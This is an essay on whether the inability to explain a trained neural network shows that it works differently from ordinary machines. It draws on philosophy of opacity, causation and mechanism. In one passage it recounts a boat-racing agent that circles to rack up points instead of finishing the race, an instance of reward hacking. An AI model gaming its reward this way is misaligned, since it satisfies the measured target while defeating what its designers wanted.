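# Does being unable to explain a learned system show that it works differently from ordinary machines?

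## What is known and what is not known about a learned system

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour depends largely on numbers that a training procedure set from examples, rather than on rules that a person wrote. Large neural networks are the best-known kind. They produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, label photographs, and help to order search results. People design and build these systems, but nobody can fully explain how a large one arrives at its outputs. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity. The claim that people lack an explanation is different from the claim that the system's parts affect one another in some way that the parts of ordinary machines do not. Some people conflate the two when they conclude that a system so hard to explain cannot be a machine in the ordinary sense.

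Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, came close to this conclusion in a conference talk that he published in October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He writes that people are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Clark, 2025). He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that the shapes really are creatures. He says his opponents would rather see a pile of clothes on a chair, so they call AI just a machine, something people can master. He also thinks AI is more like something grown than something made, because developers set up the starting conditions and get back a result too complicated for them to have designed.

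After the talk, the audience discussed whether Clark's case depends on the systems being self-aware. He says in a preamble to the published version that it does not. He is frightened by something very complex inside the systems that people can "neither fully explain or predict", and he would propose the same policies whether the odd behaviour comes from a kind of play-acting or from real self-awareness.

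The line about the creature is milder when read with that preamble. Clark is denying that AI systems are simple and predictable, so the line could also describe a complicated, unpredictable machine. One of his own examples supports this reading. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then his colleague at OpenAI, wrote about a program they had been training to play a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled endlessly, hitting the same high-score barrel, bouncing off walls and catching fire. It did this because the training had rewarded points and circling earned points. The story shows, as Clark intends, how hard it is to specify what one wants, but it also shows that bizarre behaviour can have a simple explanation.

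Readers may still take the word "creature" to make a stronger claim, that these systems belong to a different category from machines. An argument for that claim has to start from what people do and do not know about a learned system, beginning with how one works.

### How engineers build and train a neural network

A neural network works on numbers, so the program turns its input into numbers. A photograph becomes a list of brightness values, and a sentence becomes a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant as well), and passes the total through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero and leaves other totals unchanged.

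Suppose a neuron receives 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.5 and −1. The total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were 0.2, the total would be 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the neuron would pass 1.6 to the next layer. The last layer's numbers are the network's output, such as a score for each possible label for the photograph or each possible next word in a text. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, SE Gyges describes the whole network as a big stack of matrices, the tables of numbers that millions of people have studied in college mathematics.

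Training finds the weights. It usually begins with random ones. The training program feeds in an example that comes with the right answer, measures how far off the output is by a formula called the loss, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the step for a single weight, which in words comes to this:

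new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that one weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that scales the step. Suppose the network is as small as possible, with a single weight of 0.5 that multiplies its input. Given an input of 2, it outputs 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4 and the slope is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The same input now gives an output of 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44.

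Large networks repeat this step an enormous number of times, adjusting millions or billions of weights at once. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, so each adjustment changes the slopes used for the next. Developers choose the layout of the network, the learning rule and the examples, but they do not typically decide the final values of the weights, as Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. A chatbot's main training task is to predict the next word of a text. The company then trains the network further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, until it follows instructions.

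### What the makers can read and what they lack

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott lists what people know about a language model: the task it was trained on, the rule that adjusted its weights, the final value of each weight, and the exact operations that turn an input into a prediction. Some companies publish their models' weights. Others, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, keep them private, but Trott presumes that their employees collectively have this information. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel points out that someone with a neural network's weights and an image could trace the response of every neuron, layer by layer, and so work out in advance how the network will classify the image.

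According to Trott, people who say that nobody understands these models usually mean two narrower things. The first is that the models do things that nobody explicitly trained them to do. A network that learns to predict words becomes sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story knows, and no theory predicts which such abilities will appear or explains why they do. The second is that knowing the value of each weight does not reveal how the weights together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers can describe roughly what each type of component does and can give the exact arithmetic for a particular input, but they mostly lack an intermediate account of which components do which jobs.

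Gyges illustrates the second point with a poem about bees that a chatbot wrote on request in a particular metre. Gyges knows that the request caused the poem and that the training data contained poems, text about bees, and poems about bees, but has no idea what in the matrices made the poem come out as it did. Every word depended on every word of the request, the words already written, a small random factor and the exact contents of the network. A computer can trace these influences, but a summary of the trace tends to be either uninformative or still too much to take in. Gyges thinks that calling the result "just statistics" is accurate but, like calling a river just water, not very helpful.

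A reviewer of one of Trott's manuscripts objected that the research had no point because researchers already know, more or less, how transformers (the network design behind ChatGPT) work. Trott does not think many in the field hold this view. The reviewer is right that researchers know how transformers are built and trained and what arithmetic they perform, but the disagreement is over what counts as an explanation.

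A useful standard for an explanation is that it is short enough for a person to follow and lets that person correctly predict what would change if a part or an input were altered. The code and a complete printout of the weights meet half of this standard. Anyone with enough computing power can alter a weight, run the program again and see what changes. But nobody can follow a printout of several billion numbers, and the makers have no shorter description that would let them predict the changes.

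Trott compares this situation to a contraption of cogs and levers that its builders train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It learns to do so, but to everyone's surprise it also learns to drive, moving forward and backward in ways that suit its inputs. The builders have only hypotheses about why this happened and do not know which cogs are responsible. Trott's comparison conveys how little the builders would understand, but the contraption would still be made of cogs and levers.

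### Opacity belongs to a knower and a time

Philosophers most often start from a definition of opacity that comes from work on computer simulation in physics and biology. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as opaque to a given knower at a given time if the knower does not know some "epistemically relevant" element of it at that time. Humphreys did not specify which elements are relevant. Zednik suggests that they are the steps or states that the knower could cite to explain another step or the final output.

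Zednik concludes that opacity concerns knowledge and that a system is opaque only to somebody, not in itself. His example is a program that estimates the risk of a bank loan. The clerk who enters an applicant's income needs to know what the boxes on the form mean and which output to pass on. The engineer who has to improve the program needs to know which internal quantities connect the input to the output. The same program may therefore be transparent enough for the clerk but opaque to the engineer.

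Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where the knower cannot get the missing knowledge at all. This is a practical limit that depends, as Zednik notes, on the person's time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore make more of the knowledge obtainable, though perhaps not all of it. Gyges suspects that a large and perfectly optimised system, with no waste in it, would have no correct description shorter than itself. If that is right, such a system would be opaque to every human being at any date, but they would lack only a short description of it.

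In a reading of Humphreys at Crooked Timber (2026), the definition of opacity covers computational, social and natural processes, and human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense, and sometimes to themselves. How much ignorance of a process people tolerate depends on how valuable the output is and how hard it would be to observe the steps.

People use the word "opacity" more loosely than the definition. Greif remarks in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that it sometimes refers to a property of AI systems and sometimes to the situation of the humans who try to know about them. The inference from "we cannot explain it" to "it is a different sort of thing" is persuasive largely because of this double use. If opacity is a property of the system, like its weight, then an opaque system already differs from a transparent one. But if opacity is a relation between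 a system and someone trying to understand it, the difference may lie entirely in the person, and it takes further evidence or argument to show that the system itself is different.

### Where the opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three reasons why people fail to understand programs such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines. The first is that a company or state keeps the workings secret. The second is that most people are not trained to read code. The third arises from the way machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which people apply them, and it remains even when an expert has full access. Burrell traces it to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale at which human beings reason. Digressions & Impressions' *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticises her for not defining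 opacity in general, but her third kind of opacity is a variant of what Humphreys described.

A program can have one kind of opacity without the others. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It is a black box to outsiders because its owner keeps it private, though its documentation suggests that it is not too complicated to understand. Secrecy and an observer's lack of training are not evidence about how a system's parts affect one another, since publishing a program's code does not change how it runs. Only opacity from scale and complexity could support the conclusion that learned systems are a different sort of thing.

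Creel divides that remaining kind into three by asking what a skilled person with full access might still not know. The person might not know the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. They might know the algorithm but not see how the code carries it out. Or they might understand both but not know what happened in a particular run, on a particular computer with particular data. For example, cosmic rays flip stored bits in the equipment of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the program text would not reveal this. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these three kinds of knowledge without the others.

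Her cases include programs that nobody trained, such as climate models. Scientists build these up over years by joining sub-models for oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and they patch the joins with fixes that have no theoretical motivation and only make the program run. The overall algorithm may still be unclear to the people who wrote every line.

In smaller neural networks, at least, a person can follow how the code produces each neuron's response and can list every response to a particular image. But they don't learn from this why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel concludes that people know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm that the network learned.

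Speed and length do not seem to fully explain why learned systems are hard to explain. Humphreys described some computations as too fast for people to follow, but Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, and one can examine it afterwards. Length is a better candidate, because checking a big enough program by hand could take longer than a human life, but a famous computer proof suggests that other factors matter too. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their program checked 1,834 cases and ran for more than a month, and no human being can check all its steps. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, still count the program as transparent, because at any moment Appel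 and Haken could in principle say which case it was checking and by what method, a method they might have used themselves. If a neural network were trained to judge the same cases, its makers might be able to say which case it was on, but they could not generally say how it was judging that case.

### The training and the trained result

A network can be opaque in how training arrived at its weights or in how those weights produce an output. Anders Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), calls these training-opacity and inference-opacity, though he allows that in one sense such networks are not opaque at all. Stein and Raidl (June 2026) use the terms learning opacity and prediction opacity.

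Duede and Davey call the training procedure transparent, while Stein and Raidl hold that learning is opaque even to a network's designers. The two claims are compatible because they are about different things. Duede and Davey mean the rule, which is the line of arithmetic given above. They have a good case, since students in a first course on machine learning often have to write a training procedure. Stein and Raidl mean the course that the weights take when the rule runs millions of times, and they collect results that experts did not and could not foresee. In one experiment, by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network settled on a solution when its random starting weights came from one bell curve, but not when they came from another that differed in a single parameter. In another, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang changed one training image too slightly for the eye to see, and the trained network's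 classification flipped on 16 of 30 test images.

Researchers who have the learning algorithm, its settings, the data and the source code have, as Stein and Raidl put it, a complete representation of the learning process. A meteorologist, by contrast, can never measure the atmosphere exactly. Although no information is hidden from the researchers, they cannot tell even roughly what a given choice will lead to without running the process.

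Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the intrinsic structure of machine learning, not from limited access or cognitive limits. Their evidence supports the claim about access. The claim about cognitive limits is harder to accept. They mostly document the absence of one kind of understanding, a scientist's ability to see what will happen without exact calculation, and that ability surely depends on the scientist. A safer conclusion is that the structure of training explains why minds like ours cannot anticipate it. Their analysis also covers only networks without internal loops that learn from labelled examples. They suspect, but have not shown, that it extends to other methods.

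Whether a network is a machine depends more on the trained result than on how it was trained. Gyges compares training to a search. The engineers know the problem and know that the search has found some solution, but they do not know what the solution is. A full record of the search would not by itself tell them. Someone might also work out how a finished network does its job without knowing how training produced it. Stein and Raidl plausibly expect that understanding the learning would also help explain the result, but the two questions remain distinct.

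### The argument in dispute

We need the term "causal structure" to state exactly the inference that an opaque system is a different sort of thing. A system's causal structure is which of its parts affect which others, and how, as shown by what happens when somebody changes a part.

1. Nobody has an explanation of how a large neural network produces its outputs.
2. If a large neural network had the causal structure of an ordinary machine, somebody would have an explanation of how it produces its outputs.
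3. Therefore, a large neural network does not have the causal structure of an ordinary machine.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. The first is close to true. Researchers have worked out parts of some networks, so it would be more accurate to say that nobody has a full explanation, and Clark's preamble commits him to roughly that claim. It does not commit him to the second premise, which is much harder to support. People probably find the second premise plausible because of their experience with household machines. Trott does not know exactly how a toaster oven works, but he assumes that "someone, somewhere does", and he is surely right about toaster ovens. The second premise turns this assumption into a requirement, so that nothing can be a machine unless someone knows how it works.

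Search ranking is a possible counterexample to the second premise. Engineers once ordered web pages by formulas they had written themselves and later used learned models for part of the work, but the search engine remained a computer program throughout. If the engineers became less able to explain the order of the results while the program went on computing that order from its inputs and stored numbers, then the loss of an explanation does not by itself show that a machine has been replaced by something else.

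## Four things that "works like an ordinary machine" can mean

The second premise of that argument depends on the phrase "an ordinary machine", which can refer to at least four properties. A toaster has all of them. It works only through physical causes. The same setting gives much the same toast every time. The spring, the timer and the heating wires have separate jobs, and a designer put each of them there for a reason. Because household machines have all four properties, people seldom need to say which one they mean.

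A trained network running on a computer fits some of these four meanings better than others. It works by physical causes alone, and it gives the same result from the same state and input, as long as "input" includes everything that enters the calculation. Its division into parts with separate jobs is a matter of degree. Its designers did not choose its weights, so it is mostly not designed in the way an ordinary machine is.

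### Only physical causes operate

The least demanding of these properties is that only physical causes take the system from one state to the next. A system has this property if, at every step, its physical state and whatever reaches it from outside account for what happens next. A computer would lack it if its transistors switched differently while running a chatbot than their voltages required. There is no sign that this happens. The chips that run neural networks can also run weather forecasts and video games, and when one of them gets a sum wrong, engineers look for a physical fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

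The word "mechanical" used to have a narrower meaning. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000), a study of how biologists explain things, warns against thinking of mechanisms only as systems that push and pull. By its account, Galileo modelled his explanations on Archimedes's simple machines, and chemists and electricians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries later added new kinds of activity. It counts four kinds on which explanations in today's molecular biology and neurobiology ultimately rest: fitting, turning and pushing; chemical attraction and bonding; energetic processes such as diffusion; and electromagnetic processes such as the conduction of nerve impulses. A computer chip has no levers or cogs, but if that meant a neural network was not a machine, a pocket calculator would not be one either.

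From here on, "mechanical" without a qualifier means that only physical causes operate. We learn little about something by calling it mechanical in this sense, because a thunderstorm is mechanical and so, according to most biologists, is a cat. Clark's contrast between a creature and a machine therefore doesn't apply here, since the shape in the dark bedroom could be alive and still work by physical causes alone.

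### The same state and input give the same result

Determinism is a stricter property. A system is deterministic if a fixed rule gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and input. The test is to put the system back into the same state, give it the same input and compare the results.

Chatbots usually give different answers when people ask the same question twice, so they seem to fail this test. Most of the variation comes from a step called sampling. The program around the network turns the network's scores for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into probabilities and draws one token at random. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, the program will print "Lyon" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the top one. Even the random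 draws usually come from a formula that starts from a stored number, the seed, so anyone who restores the seed along with everything else gets the same draws again.

A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the reason in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Horace He and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

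The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers to a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In one of the lab's demonstrations, a program adds the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals.

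Graphics processors, which run most large networks, split their work among many small processors that may finish in an unpredictable order. The lab found that this does not explain the variation in answers, contrary to a common theory. When it multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last bit. The order of addition normally doesn't depend on which processor finishes first when a network produces an answer, although it does in one step commonly used during training.

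The number of other people using the server varied. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, so the batch size changes with traffic. The software splits up the long sums inside the network partly according to batch size, so it may add the numbers for the same request in a different order at noon than at midnight. The totals differ only slightly, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight difference can change which one the software selects, and every later token depends on that choice.

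The lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeated the diagnosis and described a version of the fix for SGLang, a program for running language models.

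Even before the fix, the server passed the test for determinism. Thinking Machines Lab points out that it would have given exactly the same answers if it had received exactly the same requests from all its users. No single user could see this, because each controlled only one of the requests. The answers varied because the way the server batched requests changed the order of some additions, though to a user the variation might have looked like spontaneity. The experiment used one model and one prompt, but the lab thinks batching explains most of the variation in nearly all such services.

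A system that failed this test could still be a machine. Machamer and colleagues require only that a mechanism work in the same way "always or for the most part" under the same conditions. A lottery machine that took its numbers from radioactive decay would give different results from the same state, and people would still call it a machine.

### The parts have separate jobs

A system is decomposable if it divides into parts that have separate, identifiable jobs and mostly do not interfere with each other. People who take clocks apart rely on this, and so do biologists. Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In their main example, a channel in the membrane of a nerve cell, each part has an identifiable job and the description has no gaps from start to finish.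 A spreading electrical charge repels a corkscrew-shaped piece of protein, the piece turns, a pore opens, and sodium ions flow in and change the charge inside the cell.

They call a description with gaps a sketch, and they call the gaps black boxes. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins that had no step for putting the amino acids, the links of the protein chain, in order. The next year James Watson proposed, wrongly, that they fell into holes of different shapes in a molecule of RNA. Cells had been putting amino acids in order all along, so the black box was a gap in the diagram.

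By this definition, a trained network running on a computer is a mechanism, at least at the level of its arithmetic, where no step between the input and the result is missing. The intermediate account that Trott says is missing would name larger parts, with jobs such as finding the subject of a sentence. The definition does not settle whether a network must have parts of that size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this field have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism.

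*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers a measure of how separate the parts are. It describes a hypothetical building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that barely hold heat back. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has nearly one temperature.

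Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time it depends only on their overall temperatures, not on the temperatures of their individual cubicles. This makes a short description possible. In a building of 100 rooms with 10 cubicles each, once each room has settled, an observer can learn about as much from 100 thermometers, one per room, as from 1,000, one per cubicle.

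To define the property exactly, Simon lists the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The building is nearly decomposable if the cubicles can be grouped so that every rate between cubicles in different groups is at most some small number, epsilon. How small epsilon must be depends on how good an approximation the analyst wants, so the property comes in degrees.

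Simon thought that systems in which almost everything affects almost everything else about equally are rare in nature. He acknowledged that they might only seem rare because observers fail to understand them, and he left open how much of the pattern comes from the world and how much from the observer. He also made an exception for the economy, where consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. Understanding Society's *Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that his view of social complexity is significantly incomplete in light of later complexity theory. These doubts matter for the second premise because, if economies and societies do not divide neatly into parts, a system's failure to do so is not a sign that it depends on anything other than ordinary causes.

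To test whether a trained network is decomposable, researchers look for groups of neurons that affect each other strongly within the group and affect other groups only weakly. They have to measure the finished network, because its layout does not show how strong the connections are. In a standard layer, every neuron can receive the output of every neuron in the layer before it, but training may set many of the weights close to zero, which leaves those connections with little effect. One network may divide well, another badly, and a third well only in some places. Simon proved his result for systems that settle over time, so it applies to a network's single pass from input to output only by analogy. In both cases, though, a system with weak links between its groups has a shorter description than one that cannot be divided this way.

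### A designer chose each part for a purpose

The last property concerns a system's history, specifically whether somebody put each part there to do a particular job. This is true of nearly every part of a bicycle, but only some parts of a trained network. Engineers could give their reasons for choosing the chip and the number of layers, but training set the individual weights. They may have decided that a layer should have 4,096 neurons without deciding what each neuron would do.

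In this sense, Clark is right that AI is more like something grown than something made. But a part can have a function even if nobody assigned it one. Machamer and colleagues treat a function as the role that something plays in a mechanism. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, which helps deliver oxygen and nutrients to the body. Biologists can establish this without asking what a designer wanted.

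Simon makes a related point with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever a customer telephones, the watchmaker has to put down his work, and any unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his progress on it. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, so he loses only a little. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. The argument doesn't require a designer, because stable units can form by chance, last, and become the material for larger units. Simon uses this to explain why so many evolved things, from molecules to animals, consist of parts within parts.

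It is unclear whether training favours separate units in the same way, because each step adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling the network piece by piece. But like evolution, training keeps what works, and it can leave a group of neurons performing a function that nobody designed. Knowing that nobody designed a part only tells us about its origin, so we have to change the part and see what happens to find out what it does.

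### Causal structure is about what would happen if a part changed

The philosopher James Woodward has worked out which changes can reveal what causes what. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, X causes Y, roughly speaking, if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that can make a difference to Y only by way of X. It has to meet four conditions:

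- It alone fixes the value of X, overriding whatever usually does so.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

The conditions rule out some familiar mistakes. A barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both. If an experimenter sets the needle to match the air pressure, the reading will still correlate with storms, but only because of the pressure. If the experimenter sets the needle by tossing a coin, the correlation disappears. Similarly, if a patient recovers because taking a pill raised his hopes, the drug in the pill did not cause the recovery.

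Two systems can match in everything anyone observes and still differ in causal structure. The encyclopedia gives an algebraic example, simplified here by adding numbers and omitting the error terms. In both systems Y = 2X, but Z = X + 3Y in the first and Z = 7X in the second. If nobody interferes, an X of 1 gives a Y of 2 and a Z of 7 in both systems, and they also match for every other X. But if somebody sets Y to 0 while X stays at 1, Z falls to 1 in the first system, where Y is one of Z's causes, and stays at 7 in the second.

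Critics object that this account is circular, since an intervention is a kind of cause. Defenders reply that experimenters routinely learn whether X causes Y by relying on other causal facts, such as how they set X, without already knowing the answer. A second objection is that the account ties causation to what people can do. But Woodward's conditions do not mention people, and a natural event can meet them. The moon's gravity causes the tides although nobody can move the moon, and it would do so even if there were no people.

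A single intervention is sometimes not enough to show what a part does. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait and a second group, normally inactive, takes over when the first fails. A geneticist who disables only the first group sees no change and may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. To find its role, the geneticist has to keep the second group switched off while varying the first. Causal structure thus includes what would happen under combinations of changes, many of which nobody will ever try.

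For example, two computing devices can compute exclusive-or in different ways. Exclusive-or gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1, and gives 0 otherwise. One device uses logic gates, small circuits that combine ones and zeros. Its OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, its AND gate gives 1 if both are, and its final stage gives 1 when the OR gate gives 1 and the AND gate gives 0, so the device computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). The other device stores four entries in memory, one for each pair of inputs, and reads out the entry for the pair it receives.

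| a | b | Either device, untouched | Gates, with the OR gate forced to 0 | Memory, with the entry for (0, 1) altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two devices give identical outputs when neither is altered. Forcing the OR gate to 0 changes two rows of the table, because both rows that should give 1 depend on that gate. Forcing the AND gate to 0 changes only the row where both inputs are 1. Changing a single entry in the memory never affects more than one row, because each row has its own entry.

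Suppose somebody now seals the devices in identical boxes and loses the labels. A person who can only feed in ones and zeros and read the results can never tell them apart. Yet in one box, forcing a certain part to 0 would still change two rows. A difference in causal structure is a fact about interventions, and it can hold whether or not anyone knows it.

Both boxes are also ordinary machines. They work by physical causes, they are deterministic, and somebody designed every part of them. But the memory has a different causal structure from the gates, so ordinary machines do not share a single causal structure that a neural network could lack. A network's causal structure may well differ from a toaster's, but that difference alone does not show that the network isn't an ordinary machine.

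## Why "we cannot explain it" does not show "it is not mechanical"

Sealing the two exclusive-or devices in boxes limited what people could find out about them without changing how they worked. The argument from opacity is therefore flawed, because it draws a conclusion about how a network works from observers' inability to explain it. In the boldest version, the conclusion is that the network is not mechanical at all, so something besides physical causes must be at work in it.

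The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, named this kind of mistake the mind projection fallacy, which means treating something in one's own mind as a real property of the world. Jaynes describes two forms. In the first, people assume that something they imagined exists, as when they explained the weather by inventing gods who controlled it. In the second, they treat their own ignorance as a fact about nature, so that "nobody knows the cause" becomes "there is no cause". Someone who concludes that ordinary causes cannot account for a network because nobody can explain it makes the second mistake. If they then attribute its behavior to a spirit, they make the first mistake too.

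Jaynes's main example is about events that seem to happen at random, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. If the clicks come independently at an average rate of λ per minute, the probability of exactly n clicks in t minutes is

e^(−λt) × (λt)^n / n!

At an average of two clicks a minute, for instance, about 13.5% of minutes should have no clicks. Jaynes argues that one could write a hundred different computer programs that fit this formula equally well, each fixing the time of the next event completely from the times of the earlier ones. A good fit therefore does not show that the events are causally independent of one another, as some writers had supposed. An experimenter who did not know the program's rule would have almost no chance of discovering it by collecting more data, and might conclude that there was no rule, when the most they could say is that "no cause was found".

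Jaynes aimed the charge at quantum theory, where many physicists hold that some events have no deeper cause. That use of it is disputed, because the physicists have more to rely on than their own ignorance. Experiments based on a theorem John Bell published in 1964 count against a broad class of hidden causes. But treating ignorance as sufficient evidence is a fallacy whether or not Jaynes was right about quantum theory.

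### Vitalism

In biology, vitalists held that living matter contains a special force or principle that dead matter lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, asks readers to imagine looking at their hand while knowing nothing of cells or biochemistry. They would know that it contains muscles, but not why muscles move when clay does not. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1852 that living creatures seem able to apply forces directly to particles inside their bodies. He later called life's influence on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on".

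Biologists have since worked out that a muscle contracts when protein filaments slide past each other, using energy from a chemical reaction. Muscles contracted in the same way in Kelvin's time, so the explanation changed only what biologists knew. Yudkowsky writes that ignorance "exists in the map, not in the territory".

Yudkowsky lists four signs that an answer has only renamed a mystery:

- It ends people's curiosity without telling them what to expect.
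- It has no moving parts.
- Its supporters are proud that the phenomenon defeats ordinary science.
- The phenomenon remains as mysterious as it was before.

A person who attributed muscle movement to a vital force could not predict whether a moving hand would give off heat or absorb it. Similarly, nobody can use the claim that a network is not an ordinary machine to predict what it will do if a weight changes.

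Commenters on the post objected that vitalists did make a prediction, which was that chemists could never make the substances of living bodies from lifeless ingredients. Friedrich Wöhler contradicted it in 1828 by making urea, a component of urine. The objection is a good one, because a vitalist who made that prediction had a real hypothesis, though a wrong one. Anyone who thinks that neural networks work by different causes can likewise avoid the fallacy by naming an experiment whose result would differ if they were right.

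Kelvin was also partly right. He thought that the animal body probably does not work as a heat engine, and it doesn't. Muscles use chemical energy directly, without first turning it into heat as a steam engine does. So living bodies did differ from the engines of his day, but they were not beyond physics and chemistry. Biologists filled this gap, but that does not guarantee that researchers will fill every other one.

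### The same program without its labels

An engineer can make a program harder to explain without changing how it runs. Suppose a company's payroll program has a routine called "overtime_pay" and a comment saying that the rate goes up after forty hours. A compiler translates the program into instructions for the processor, such as fetching a number, comparing it with 40 and multiplying it by another number. The compiler leaves out the comment, but it may store the routine's name in a table that helps programmers find errors. A standard tool can then delete that table, producing what programmers call a stripped program.

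The engineer now sees only numbered locations where the names used to be, and may need days to find the routine that handles overtime. The processor still runs the same instructions in the same order, and every employee gets the same pay. If the engineer changed the 40 to 35, the same pay slips would change in either version. Removing the names made the program more opaque without changing its causal structure. It will become less opaque if somebody works out what the routines do and labels them again.

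Deleting a payroll program's table of labels makes the program harder to explain, but it is still a machine and runs as before, because the processor never uses the table during the run. A machine therefore does not have to be explicable, and its opacity can change while its causal structure stays fixed. A neural network differs from this program because nobody ever had labels for most of its parts, so we cannot infer from this example what a network's causal structure is like.

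### What an outsider can learn from inputs and outputs

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered a similar argument that people are not machines because machines follow definite rules and no set of rules covers everything a person should do. Turing agreed that nobody could write a rule of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", for every situation. But he distinguished these rules from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if somebody pinches him. A body could obey such laws without anyone knowing them. We can find them only by observation, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which an observer could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

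Turing supported this with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not yet tried.

Waiting would not help, because there are 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers, counting those that start with zeros. At two seconds each, trying them all would take over 600 million years. In the thousand years Turing suggested as a reasonable time for a search, an observer could try fewer than two in every million. The rest would stay unknown unless the observer noticed a pattern. Turing had the program and could have worked out any reply by following it.

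The mathematician Edward Moore proved a limit on what we can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, such a machine receives an input, gives an output and moves to a state that depends on its present state and the input. Moore showed that for any such machine, and any finite experiment that feeds in inputs and records outputs, there are other machines that would have given the same record but that a further experiment could distinguish from the first.

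Suppose a box has one button and has printed 0 on each of 1,000 presses. It may always print 0, or it may contain a counter that makes it print 1 on press 1,001. If press 1,001 also gives 0, the counter may be set to 1,002, so no finite number of presses rules out every such counter. Knowing a limit on the number of internal states helps, because a long enough count needs more states than the limit allows. Even then, two devices that always give the same outputs can differ inside, as the two exclusive-or boxes did.

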